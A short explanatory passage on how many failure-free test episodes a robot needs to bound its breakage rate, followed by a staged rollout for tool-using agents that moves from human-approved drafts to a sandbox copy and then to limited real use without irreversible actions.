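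It takes many test episodes to show that a failure is rare. If nothing breaks in 60 episodes, the true breakage rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 episodes without a breakage, or five hours of movement plus the time to reset the table. The result applies only to the dishes and kitchens tested.

A tool-using agent can follow the same stages. It can first draft actions for a person to approve, then work in a copy of the service, and then handle real requests with a low spending limit and no permission to take irreversible actions.
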